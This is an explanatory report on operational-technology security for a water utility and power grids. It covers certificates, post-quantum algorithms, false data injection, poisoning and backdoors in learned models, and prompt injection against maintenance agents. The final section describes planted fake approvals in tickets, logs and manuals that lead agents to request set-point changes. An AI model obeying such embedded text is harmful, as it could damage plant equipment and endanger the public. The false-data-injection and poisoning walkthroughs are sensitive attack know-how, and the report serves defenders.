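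CISA collected owners' reasons for hesitating in *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, published on 10 February 2026, according to MeriTalk. CISA's acting director described the project as a year of "customer-led research" (quoted in ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack*). Equipment manufacturers and standards bodies also took part (WaterISAC, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*, 2026). The interviews are good evidence of why owners hesitate, but they do not measure how common each reason is.

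### What owners told CISA

CISA interviewed owners and operators of water, transport, chemical, energy, and food and agriculture systems, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes their answers in detail. The interviewees wanted signed messages, but upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did, and some manufacturers charge a licence fee. Owners also have to train staff and connect their equipment to a system that manages certificates. Many found network segmentation and monitoring easier to justify because they could predict the cost.

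GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA doubts the reliability of segmentation, because Chinese state-sponsored intruders have repeatedly reached field networks that owners believed were segmented. It concludes that segmentation alone is no longer enough. That may be right for a large electricity company, but a PLC that supports no secure protocol must still rely on segmentation and a gateway unless it is replaced.

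Many interviewees assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything. They worried that their monitoring tools and engineers looking for a fault would no longer be able to read the traffic. Signing without encryption leaves the traffic readable, so this barrier was partly a misunderstanding.

Most interviewees described PKI as difficult to set up and maintain, and needed an outside company to help. Operators look after the field devices and a security team looks after the PKI, but often neither is fully responsible for a certificate from issue to replacement. At the water company, an expiry warning might go to an office analyst who cannot enter the pumping station, while the engineer who can open the cabinet has no permission to issue certificates.

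Hiring an outside company does not solve this problem. According to GovWin IQ, CISA found that poor contracts with such companies had contributed to weak security. One owner had to remove a whole system after the supplier of its proprietary technology went out of business. A company that outsources its PKI should at least keep control of its root key and maintain a list of every certificate in use.

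Interviewees also feared that a device would drop a critical safety message because a certificate had expired. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buying guide written with eleven partner agencies, acknowledges that even mature IT organisations suffer downtime because they forget to replace certificates. The fear is reasonable, because every certificate expires on a known date but may never be needed to stop an intruder.

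### Renewal

A controller that supports automatic renewal can replace its certificate without a site visit. Well before expiry, it creates a new key pair and sends the authority a request signed with its old key, which proves the request comes from the same device. The authority returns a new certificate, and the controller starts using it while the old one is still valid. If a controller with a one-year certificate first tries to renew it after eight months, engineers have four months to fix any failure.

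Suppose the water company keeps 200 controllers for 15 years and renews their certificates by hand. With one-year certificates, it has to install 200 × 15 = 3,000 of them, and if staff miss one renewal in 500, six certificates will lapse. Five-year certificates reduce the total to 600 and the expected lapses to about one, but a thief who copies a private key could use it for up to five years unless the company revokes the certificate. Each manual renewal may also interrupt the process, because some controllers, such as the Siemens PLC in Heinl and colleagues' test factory, need a restart.

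The authorities' certificates also expire. An issuing authority whose certificate has three years left should not issue five-year certificates, because devices will stop accepting them when the authority's certificate expires. The root certificate is the hardest to replace because every device stores a copy. The company has to load the new root onto all devices before using any certificate that depends on it, and keep the old root until no certificates that depend on it are in use. A spare controller that was in storage during the change may have only the old root, in which case it will reject the SCADA server when an engineer installs it in an emergency.

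### Revocation and clocks without the internet

If a thief takes the controller from the cabinet beside the hill tank, the company needs its other devices to stop trusting that controller's certificate at once. Office computers can check with an online service whether a certificate is still valid. The company can run such a service inside a closed control network, but new connections then depend on that service.

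The usual alternative is a certificate revocation list, a signed file containing the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. Each device keeps a copy and can check it while the authority is offline. The list can enter the control network through a staging server in the buffer zone, or an engineer can carry it to a remote site.

Each revocation list states when the next one is due. With daily lists, a stolen key should stop working within about a day of its revocation. But if the certificate authority breaks down over a weekend, devices are left with an outdated list and must either refuse new connections or keep relying on it. Monthly lists seldom expire before the next one arrives, but they may leave a stolen key usable for a month. Some devices cannot process revocation lists at all, so staff have to remove the stolen controller from the list of permitted partners on each of those devices.

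Very short-lived certificates make revocation less important, because a stolen key soon becomes useless anyway. They suit cloud servers better than a pumping station whose radio link may be down for longer than the certificate lasts.

A device checks these dates against its own clock. If a controller's backup battery is dead, its clock may reset to 1970 after a power cut, and every certificate then appears to be not yet valid. A plant isolated from the internet can keep its clocks correct by running its own time server with a satellite receiver. Small errors rarely matter. A clock that is ten minutes off causes problems only just after an authority issues a certificate or just before it expires, and authorities can avoid the first problem by setting the start time slightly in the past.

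An intruder who can change the clock is more dangerous. The standard network time protocol is often used without authentication, so an intruder may be able to move a controller's clock forward until the controller rejects every certificate, or back until it accepts an expired one. Protecting the time messages with certificates is circular, because the controller needs the correct time to check the time server's certificate. As a partial remedy, the controller can save the latest time it has recorded and reject any earlier one.

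### What should happen when a certificate expires?

In the April 2026 guide to zero trust, CISA and its partners call digital signatures generally safer than full encryption because "expired certificates will not halt operations if communications remain in the clear". This holds only if the receiver accepts messages it cannot fully verify. A controller that requires a valid certificate will reject a signed "start pump" command after the expiry date, just as it would not open an encrypted channel, while one that ignores expiry dates can keep using both signed commands and encrypted channels.

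Signing does have a narrower advantage over encryption. If a key is lost or the two ends cannot agree on one, an operator can still read a signed water level and decide whether to believe it, but nobody can read an encrypted one.

Accepting a message after a failed check trades security for continuity, and the price depends on which check the receiver skips:

| Receiver's rule | After a certificate expires | What an intruder can do |
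|---|---|---|
| Reject every message that fails a check | Traffic stops | Very little without a valid key |
| Ignore only the expiry date, and raise an alarm | Traffic continues | Use an old stolen key |
| Accept messages even if the signature is wrong, and log the failure | Traffic continues | Forge commands, leaving a log entry |
| Fall back to an unprotected connection | Traffic continues | Force the fallback, then forge commands |

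The second rule weakens security the least, because a signature does not become easier to forge on the day its certificate expires. But authorities often drop expired certificates from their revocation lists to keep the lists short. If the company revokes the stolen controller's certificate in March and it expires in June, a receiver that ignores expiry dates may trust the thief again in July. A plant that tolerates expired certificates therefore needs an authority that keeps revoked certificates on the list after they expire.

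IEC 62443-3-3, which sets system requirements within the industrial security standards, requires that a certificate authority failure not interrupt essential functions in a high-availability control system. A plant can meet this requirement without accepting bad certificates, because devices that store the root certificates and revocation lists can keep checking each other while the authority is down. Problems start only if the outage lasts until a certificate or revocation list expires.

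CISA's *Secure by Demand* goes further, advising owners to buy products whose certificates "fail loudly" while critical processes continue. For plants with little experience of certificates, it suggests an interim mode that logs an expired certificate but does not block communication. According to GovWin IQ, the interview study similarly recommends that plants start by signing messages without encrypting or dropping any, then tighten the rules as confidence grows.

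This is sensible advice for a running plant, but a log entry is no warning if nobody reads the log, and an interim setting can easily last as long as the controller. An owner should therefore set an enforcement date at the start and send expiry warnings to the control room as well as the security team.

The plant can also set a different rule for each connection, as it can when a policy engine fails. The pumps could keep accepting the SCADA server's commands after a certificate expires, with an alarm. A new control program or a vendor's remote login can usually wait for a new certificate, so the controller or jump host should reject it if the certificate has expired. CISA lists remote access, firmware uploads and changes to control logic among the first things to secure, so the strict rule would protect high-priority connections where blocking access does the least harm.

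### Weaknesses in ageing algorithms

Renewal gives a device a new key but usually leaves the algorithm unchanged, and a controller bought in 2026 may still be running in the 2040s.

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). NIST stopped approving keys of this length for new signatures after 2013, so well-maintained office systems should no longer depend on them. Control networks contain older equipment, including many of the OPC UA servers that Dahlmanns and colleagues found on the internet in 2020.

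A short key in a device's certificate is fairly easy to replace if the device supports longer ones, but a short key that the manufacturer built into the controller to check firmware may be permanent. An attacker could buy one controller, read out this public key and factor it to obtain the private key. They could then sign malicious firmware for every controller that relies on the same key.

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned more broadly that several AI companies had reported findings that weaken some of today's cryptography. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them common on websites.

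Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch that keeps the same algorithm cannot remove them. They do not affect NIST's quantum-safe standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to quantum-safe algorithms by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

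In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly. The article appeared two days before the companies' statement, but the two are compatible because a mathematical weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

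*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. This matters less for a water company than for a government ministry, because last year's tank levels have little value, but recorded traffic may still contain passwords or control programs that remain in use. Forged signatures are a separate risk, and they work only on devices that still trust the old algorithm. The time a plant takes to replace that algorithm therefore matters more than the age of its recorded data.

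### The timetable for quantum-safe algorithms

Governments were already planning to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography before the AI findings, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would very likely break both. NIST published its first three quantum-safe standards in August 2024. Its draft plan from that November would discourage the use of 2048-bit RSA after 2030 and forbid all RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2035. Under the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules, new purchases for US national security systems generally have to support the approved algorithms from 1 January 2027. On 2 December the NSA urged these systems' operators and vendors to speed up the transition immediately. A town's water company may buy from the same manufacturers, although it is not a national security system.

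CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) predicts that control systems may be among the last to adopt post-quantum cryptography because of their long patching cycles, slow hardware replacement and strict procedures. Some controllers may lack the processing power for the new algorithms, and their owners would have to replace them or put a capable device in front of them.

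But control networks have less to replace than office networks, because they use public-key cryptography in fewer places. CISA also expects methods based on shared secret keys to stay secure against quantum computers, at least for the near future, if the keys are long enough. These methods include the MACs that protect most messages after a secure channel opens. Certificates, the exchange that sets up shared keys, and signatures on firmware and programs do need replacing. CISA would start with devices at the edge of the network, especially those that communicate over the internet.

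Owners can prepare by buying crypto-agile equipment, which can switch to new algorithms through a software update. During the transition, devices will have to accept both old and new algorithms, because no plant can convert every controller at once. An attacker who can forge the old signatures can keep using them until the owner disables the old algorithm, so the whole group may remain vulnerable until the last controller is converted.

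### Long signatures on a slow radio link

Quantum-safe signatures are much longer than the ones they replace, which matters on the old serial radio links that many remote sites use. Suppose the water company's link carries 9,600 bits per second and needs 10 bits for each byte, including the start and stop bits. It can then send 960 bytes per second. ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve method, produces a 64-byte signature. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main quantum-safe signature standard, produces one of 2,420 bytes. The table adds a 16-byte MAC for comparison and assumes that 20 sites take turns on the same radio channel:

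| Protection | Bytes | Time for one message | Time for one reply from each of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 16 | 0.02 s | 0.3 s |
| ECDSA signature | 64 | 0.07 s | 1.3 s |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 | 2.5 s | 50.4 s |

With ECDSA, the server could still poll every site every five seconds. With ML-DSA-44, signatures on the replies alone would use most of a minute, and signing the server's requests as well would take 101 seconds. The company should therefore keep MACs for routine messages and use the long ML-DSA-44 signatures only to open a channel.

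Even that is slow. Suppose each side sends its own certificate, its issuing authority's certificate and one signature. An ML-DSA-44 certificate contains a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature, so each side sends at least 2 × (1,312 + 2,420) + 2,420 = 9,884 bytes. Setting up a shared key with ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of NIST's quantum-safe key-exchange method, adds 1,568 bytes. The total is 2 × 9,884 + 1,568 = 21,336 bytes, which takes 22 seconds to send. A comparable exchange with elliptic curves takes about 0.8 seconds.

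A delay of 22 seconds once a day is tolerable, but after a regional power cut all 20 sites may need to reconnect over the same channel. This would take more than seven minutes, and operators could not see some of the tanks until the last site had reconnected. If the devices already store each other's certificates, they need to send only the two signatures and the key material, 6,408 bytes in all. All 20 sites could then reconnect in a little over two minutes. The interview study recommends that manufacturers publish bandwidth and performance figures, which would let owners do this calculation for a real product before buying it.

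Firmware is a much easier case because an ML-DSA-44 signature adds only two and a half seconds to a one-megabyte update, which already takes about 17 minutes over this link.

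## How can an attacker mislead a model that reads sensor data?

A signature on a measurement proves which device sent it, but a genuine device can send a false number. An attacker who can falsify measurements may not need to send any commands, because operators or software relying on them may take the harmful action themselves. One form of this attack, false data injection, is a good starting point because its mathematics is exact. Researchers worked it out for power grids before learned models were common there.

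### False data injection in a power grid

State estimation combines a grid's meter readings into one consistent estimate of its condition. Operators use this estimate to judge, for example, whether the grid could keep running if it lost a generator. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker could introduce errors of any size into the estimate without triggering the usual check for bad readings.

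They used a simplified model of the grid, in which

z = Hx + e

z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown state variables, and e the list of small meter errors. In this model the state variables are voltage angles, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each substation, and the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. H is a matrix with one row for each meter and one column for each state variable. Its entries depend on how the lines connect the substations and on the lines' electrical properties.

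A grid normally has more meters than state variables, so the readings can be partly checked against each other. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then the residual z − Hx̂, which is the actual readings z minus the readings Hx̂ that the estimate implies. If the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. A broken meter usually produces a large residual because its reading is inconsistent with those of neighbouring meters.

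Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c, a list of errors of their choice. They add a = Hc to the readings, with this result:

1. The control centre receives z + Hc instead of z.
2. It calculates its estimate by multiplying the readings by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Multiplying the added part, Hc, gives (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = c. The new estimate is therefore x̂ + c.
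3. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before.

The attacker sends the readings that accurate meters would give if the grid were in a different state. The residual test only measures whether the readings are consistent with each other, and the false readings are as consistent as the real ones were.

For example, suppose a grid has three substations, A, B and C. The angle at A is zero, and the units are such that one unit of angle difference moves one megawatt. If the angles at B and C are x₁ and x₂, the line from B to A carries x₁, the line from C to A carries x₂, and the line from B to C carries x₁ − x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the meters typically err by one megawatt and the operator accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the threshold for the residual is 1.96.

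| | B to A | C to A | B to C | Estimate (x₁, x₂) | Residual | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 51 | 20 | 28 | (50, 21) | (1, −1, −1) | 1.73 |
| One meter raised by 12 | 63 | 20 | 28 | (58, 25) | (5, −5, −5) | 8.66 |
| Two meters raised by 12 | 63 | 20 | 40 | (62, 21) | (1, −1, −1) | 1.73 |

The crude attack in the second row sets off the alarm. In the third row, the attacker chose c = (12, 0), so a = Hc = (12, 0, 12), and the alarm stays silent. If the line from B to A has a limit of 60 megawatts, operators see an overload that does not exist and may cut a generator's output. The attacker could also hide a real overload by subtracting 12 instead.

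### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker has to know H and be able to change the right readings. Liu and colleagues also proved, as *ConAML* (2020) restates, that an undetectable attack always exists for anyone who controls more than m − n meters. In the three-substation grid, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. An attacker who chooses the meters well can need far fewer than m − n. In simulations of a 300-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point, such as a substation) with 1,122 meters, the attacker needed only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable.

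Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) expanded the work under the same title and were more cautious about how practical the attack is. H changes whenever a utility takes a line out for maintenance or a breaker trips, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice something wrong. The simplified model becomes inaccurate for large grids, so an attack based on it may have a limited effect there.

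Xiao and Weng (2026) later overcame some of these obstacles in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. They attacked the full, nonlinear form of state estimation without knowing the grid's line data. They trained a neural network on 1,440 sets of past readings from each of six simulated grids, with 14 to 200 buses, and built in the general equations that apply to every such grid. When the detection threshold was set for 5% false alarms, more than 95% of the altered readings passed, so they caused no more alarms than unaltered ones. The attack shifted the whole estimated state, which would presumably require control of readings across the grid. An intruder on the server that collects the readings might have that control, but an intruder at a single substation would not.

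The result also gives utilities a reason to keep old measurements confidential, since a stolen copy of the historian's data may reveal enough about H to make an attack possible. CISA warns that intruders can use centralised operational data to plan attacks with more targeted physical effects.

### Small changes to a forecast's inputs

Some inputs affect a learned model's output much more than others, and an attacker can exploit this. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how sensitive the output is to each input, and one who can only submit queries can estimate it. For example, if raising yesterday's noon temperature by 0.1 degrees adds 3 kilowatts to a demand forecast and lowering it by 0.1 degrees subtracts 3, the sensitivity is 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 kilowatts per degree. The attacker repeats this for each input, then changes those with the greatest effect by amounts small enough to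 look normal. Researchers call the altered values adversarial inputs.

In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated an attack on the model a utility uses to forecast how much demand will return at each stage of recovery from a blackout. The simulated network had 123 buses and split into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own generators. The attacker could query the forecasting model but not see inside it, and altered only weather data, which utilities often buy from outside services without strong authentication. Changing four weather entries left 81% of one microgrid's load without power. Six changes left 22% unrestored in a second microgrid, and eight left about 1% unrestored in a third. The fourth recovered fully.

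A small forecast error was enough for the attack to succeed. In a run with eight changed entries, the worst-hit microgrid failed at a stage where the forecast load was 2,822 kilowatts and the actual load was 2,844, a difference of less than 1%. A forecast made from unaltered data can easily be wrong by that much. The simulated plan seems to have had almost no spare generating capacity at that stage, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping a reserve during restoration than for distrusting weather data in particular.

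Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found much less damage in another setting. They simulated factories that use a neural network's forecasts of German day-ahead prices to shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and altered its inputs, such as wind and demand forecasts. In one version, the attacker tried to invert the day's forecast price curve so that a factory would buy power when it was expensive. When the changes were small enough to be hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings over constant production.

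The two attacks differ mainly in what depends on the forecast. A factory that buys power at the wrong hour loses some money but still makes its product, because its schedule must stay within the limits of the process regardless of the forecast. A microgrid with no reserve fails as soon as demand exceeds supply. Operators can therefore learn more about their risk by examining what happens when a forecast is wrong than by measuring how easily an attacker can make it wrong.

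Attackers can also alter the inputs of a model that controls equipment directly. One defence is adversarial training, in which engineers include altered inputs in the training data so that the model learns to handle them. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a voltage controller this way against an attacker who knew the model. They report that it kept voltages stable in simulated attacks. However, Kortmann and Cramer cite earlier studies in which adversarial training made solar and wind forecasts more robust but less accurate.

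### Poisoned training data

An adversarial input affects one forecast. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead changes the records a model learns from, and every later output may be wrong until someone retrains the model on clean data. In a plant, the obvious target is the historian.

Poisoning takes several forms. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which uses image-recognition tests, distinguishes label flipping from backdoors. In a pump-maintenance model, an attacker could flip labels by marking the weeks before past breakdowns as normal operation, so that the model learns to ignore the warning signs. With a backdoor, the model works normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, such as an odd sequence of pressures, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

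Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, studied a more direct way to cause physical damage. Engineers sometimes design a controller from recorded measurements without building a mathematical model of the process. The attacker in this study could read and rewrite the stored measurements, but knew neither the equations of the process nor the engineers' design method.

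The water company's tank is a simple example. Suppose each time step multiplies the gap between the actual and target levels by λ. The gap shrinks if λ is between −1 and 1, and grows if λ is outside that range. The attacker alters the records so that every λ appears to be 2 lower than it really is. The engineers choose a controller that seems to give λ = 0.5, and expect a gap of 10 centimetres to shrink to 5 and then 2.5. The true λ is 2.5, so the gap grows to 25 centimetres and then to 62.5. Any design that looks stable has an apparent λ between −1 and 1, so its true λ is between 1 and 3 and it is unstable. Digge and colleagues proved the general version for linear systems and confirmed it in a simulated chemical reactor. They also proved that no shift smaller than 2 can guarantee this result.

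An engineer who plotted the data would probably notice a shift of that size and question it. The altered reactor records moved further and further from the true ones within a few time steps. A tank that nobody fills or empties keeps its level, but in the altered records the level would seem to swing from above the target to below it at every step. The attack is more dangerous where software designs the controller and nobody looks at the records, or where the plant skips a cautious trial run.

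In grid operation, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned three neural networks that choose how much power each generator should produce. The attacker knew the training data and roughly how the networks were built, and could change each demand figure by up to 75%. The networks differed in how they handled physical limits, such as the capacity of a line:

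| How the network handles limits | Average cost error, clean data | Average cost error, poisoned | Average violation of limits, clean data | Average violation of limits, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises violations during training | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30 |
| Corrects its answer afterwards | 2% | 277% | 0.10 | 33 |
| Allows only answers within the limits | 4% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The study measures violations in its own units. Agah and colleagues argue that operators would have struggled to notice changes of 75% because most input values were very small. That is doubtful for a real utility, which can compare its records with customers' bills. The training set also had only 200 samples, and two of the three researchers had helped design the network that did best. But the advantage of fixed limits does not depend on the exact figures. A poisoned network restricted to permitted outputs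 may waste money, but it cannot produce an output that would overload a line unless the attacker has also changed the limits.

### Altered model files and vendor updates

An attacker who can write to the computer that stores a trained model can alter the model directly instead of manipulating its data. A model file consists mostly of numbers, and changing a few of them could make a demand forecast 20% too low on public holidays but leave it correct on every other day, so tests on ordinary days would not reveal the change. Some file formats can also contain code that runs when a computer loads the model, which would give the attacker access to that computer as well.

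None of the experiments described here changed a model file, so they don't show how doing so would affect a power or water system. The available evidence is about how an attacker could deliver an altered model. Vardhan and colleagues point to SolarWinds in 2020 and Kaseya in 2021, two software suppliers whose products attackers used to reach many customers at once. The Kaseya attack reached companies with control networks through the contractors that managed their computers. A supplier that sends the same model for predicting pump failures to hundreds of utilities would be a similar target. A utility that buys finished forecasts also depends on its supplier's security. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load-forecasting provider but doesn't say what the attackers did.

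As with control programs, a signature on the model file does not reveal changes an attacker made before the supplier signed it, including changes to the training data.

### Telling an attack from drift

Models also become less accurate without an attack. CISA calls this model drift and attributes it to new data that the training data did not represent, for example after a change in the production process. If a developer builds 300 houses below the hill tank, the demand forecast will be too low every evening, even though every sensor is accurate and the model file is unchanged.

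Distinguishing an attack from drift matters because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. If an attacker has been falsifying that data, retraining fits the model to the false values. An attacker could encourage retraining by shifting readings slowly, so that the growing errors look like drift.

Three checks help to separate the causes. Staff can check the model file's hash against the approved version. They can compare the historian's recent values with an independent source, such as a gauge that an operator reads on site. They can also look for a physical explanation, such as new customers, a replaced pump or unusual weather. Retraining is appropriate if the file is unchanged, the readings are correct and demand has really grown. If the readings disagree with the gauge, staff should find out why before they train a model on them. The cause may not be an attack,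 since sensors also wear out and lose their calibration.

### What signed measurements cannot prove

Authentication stops some of these attacks completely. If an intruder on the radio link adds Hc to signed readings, the control centre rejects the altered messages. But the PLC beside the hill tank, like a protocol gateway, signs whatever value it receives, and the sensor sends it the measurement as a current on an ordinary wire. Someone who opens the cabinet and feeds 12.4 milliamperes into the PLC's input can make it sign "4.2 metres" whatever the true level is.

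| Where the attacker changes the level reading | Does the PLC's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| On the radio link to the control room | Yes |
| In the historian | Only if the historian stores the signatures and someone checks them before training |
| In the PLC, using its own key | No |
| On the wire between the sensor and the PLC | No |
| At the sensor | No |

TLS does not help with the historian, because its protection ends at the SCADA server.

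*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) considers both remote and physical tampering with a water treatment testbed. In one scenario, the attacker makes the water level in a tank appear higher than it is, so the controller keeps the pump running until the tank is empty, and the pump may burn out.

Redundant sensors partly address this gap. If the hill tank had three level sensors and the plant used the middle value, one false reading could not push the result outside the range of the two accurate ones, but an attacker who controlled two sensors could. If all three are wired to the same PLC, an intruder in that PLC controls all three readings, so at least one sensor should report by a separate route.

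A utility can use the mathematics of state estimation to find where extra protection is most useful. In the three-substation grid, suppose the utility secures the meters on the lines from C to A and from B to C against all tampering. An undetectable attack would then have to leave both readings unchanged. That would keep x₂ and x₁ − x₂ the same, and therefore x₁ too, so no undetectable attack could change the estimate. More generally, if the secured meters are enough to determine every state variable, an attacker cannot shift the estimate without changing the residual. A utility therefore doesn't have to secure every meter, but it needs at least as many secure meters as there are state variables.

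Physical consistency checks compare different kinds of measurement. Suppose the hill tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, the pumps deliver 100 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 60. The level should rise by 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2 metres an hour, or one metre in five hours. If the level sensor still reports 4.2 metres after that time, at least one reading is wrong. To avoid discovery, the attacker would also have to falsify a flow reading.

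*Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) tested how much such checks achieve in simulated water networks. False readings that ignored the physics left up to 400 gallons a minute unaccounted for, which a simple balance check would catch. Coordinated false readings left almost no discrepancy. In the larger network, changing one pump's flow reading and the demand reading next to it by no more than 5% for five hours raised the day's pumping cost by 62.74%. A conventional optimisation program, not a learned model, chose the pump speeds, so replacing AI with older software would not remove this risk. The increase may be smaller at a real utility, because the simulation let pumps run at speeds close to zero, which utilities usually prevent.

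Checks that add up small deviations over time constrained this attacker more than checks that look at a single moment, but they need separate tuning for each sensor and cause more false alarms. Albustami and Taha note that many water networks don't have enough sensors or a well-calibrated hydraulic model for full state estimation. A small utility could start with a single balance check like the one for the hill tank, which needs only a level sensor and two flow meters.

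## What risks do language models and AI agents add?

A language model takes text as input as well as measurements, so an attacker can mislead it without tampering with a sensor, perhaps with only a sentence in a maintenance ticket. The model can also make serious mistakes without any attacker, and it may require the control network to connect to outside services it did not use before.

### How a maintenance agent works

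Suppose the water company gives its engineers an AI agent that helps with maintenance. The language model itself only takes in text and produces text. Other software, called the host, runs the conversation and carries out the model's requests for data or actions, known as tool calls. An engineer might ask why pump 2 stopped during the night:

1. The host sends the model the question, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools.
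2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request for the pump's motor current between midnight and 4 a.m.
3. The host passes the call to a program that queries the historian, and adds the result to the text.
4. The model requests the night's alarm messages, earlier work orders and the manual's pages on overheating, and the host adds these too.
5. The model writes an explanation and drafts a work order. If the host offers a tool for it, the model may also ask to start another pump.

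The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for such tools. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 so that developers would not have to connect every AI application to every tool separately. Each tool provider runs an MCP server that any compatible host can use.

Researchers have already built MCP servers for industrial equipment. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that use MCP to call a machine's functions over OPC UA. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents servers for Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT, a messaging protocol common in sensor networks. The Modbus server has 17 tools, including some that write to registers. An owner can turn off writing, and the server rejects any number too large for a register.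 This size check would not protect the hill tank, because a target of nine metres is 900 centimetres, well below the register's maximum of 65,535.

All 480 of their test runs under normal conditions succeeded. Scripts chose the tool calls and the devices were simulated, so the runs show that the connection works, but not whether a model would use it sensibly.

Agents may read a large amount of data. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a set of 141 test scenarios for maintenance agents, uses 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders from 11 years. At a real plant, contractors and suppliers write some of the text in such records, and the company may not know exactly who wrote the rest.

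### Instructions hidden in a ticket or manual

The engineer's question, the company's instructions and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

At the water company, a ticket might include a note falsely claiming that the control room has approved a new target level for the hill tank, with an instruction to enter it. A careful engineer would phone the control room to check, but a model may make the change without checking. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, includes fake approvals, fake emergencies and false claims of vendor authority, placed in tickets, alerts, logs and runbooks. Logs are a particularly easy route because outsiders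 can influence what they contain. For example, a failed login may leave a user name chosen by the attacker in the log.

Attackers could also influence a language model through vendor manuals. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposes how to drain tanks in a water treatment testbed, and the software adds passages from the plant's manual that list alarm thresholds and prohibited actions to the model's prompt. Someone who altered the manual could therefore change the limits the model works with.

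*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested prompt injection on industrial paperwork. Five models produced documents such as safety summaries, inspection reports, and work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). In half of the trials, the researchers added the malicious text directly to the prompt, which an outsider usually cannot do. When they hid it in a source document, the success rate was 57.0%.

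The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three small models with downloadable weights, 55.8% against OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 10.7% against a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Claude almost never followed text that openly told it to ignore its instructions, but text that replaced a true fact with a false one worked in 45% of trials. Across all five models, such false facts got into the maintenance work orders 97% of the time.

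This weakness will be hard to remove because real technicians' notes often correct a data sheet, and a model that ignored every correction would be useless. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources. They used synthetic documents and checked only whether the false text appeared in the output, not whether a maintenance crew would have acted on it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested agents with 12 simulated tools, one of which changed a set point. Two small open models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the larger one did so more often. Marking untrusted text and adding a second model to detect attacks cut the rates to 12% and 0%. However, these attacks were fixed in advance. In earlier research that the paper cites, attackers who adapted to the defences bypassed 12 of them, most with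 a success rate above 90%.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of security assistants that read logs, reports that newer commercial models largely resist direct instructions hidden in the logs. An attacker would probably have to insert a plausible false statement instead.

### Simulated control rooms and grids

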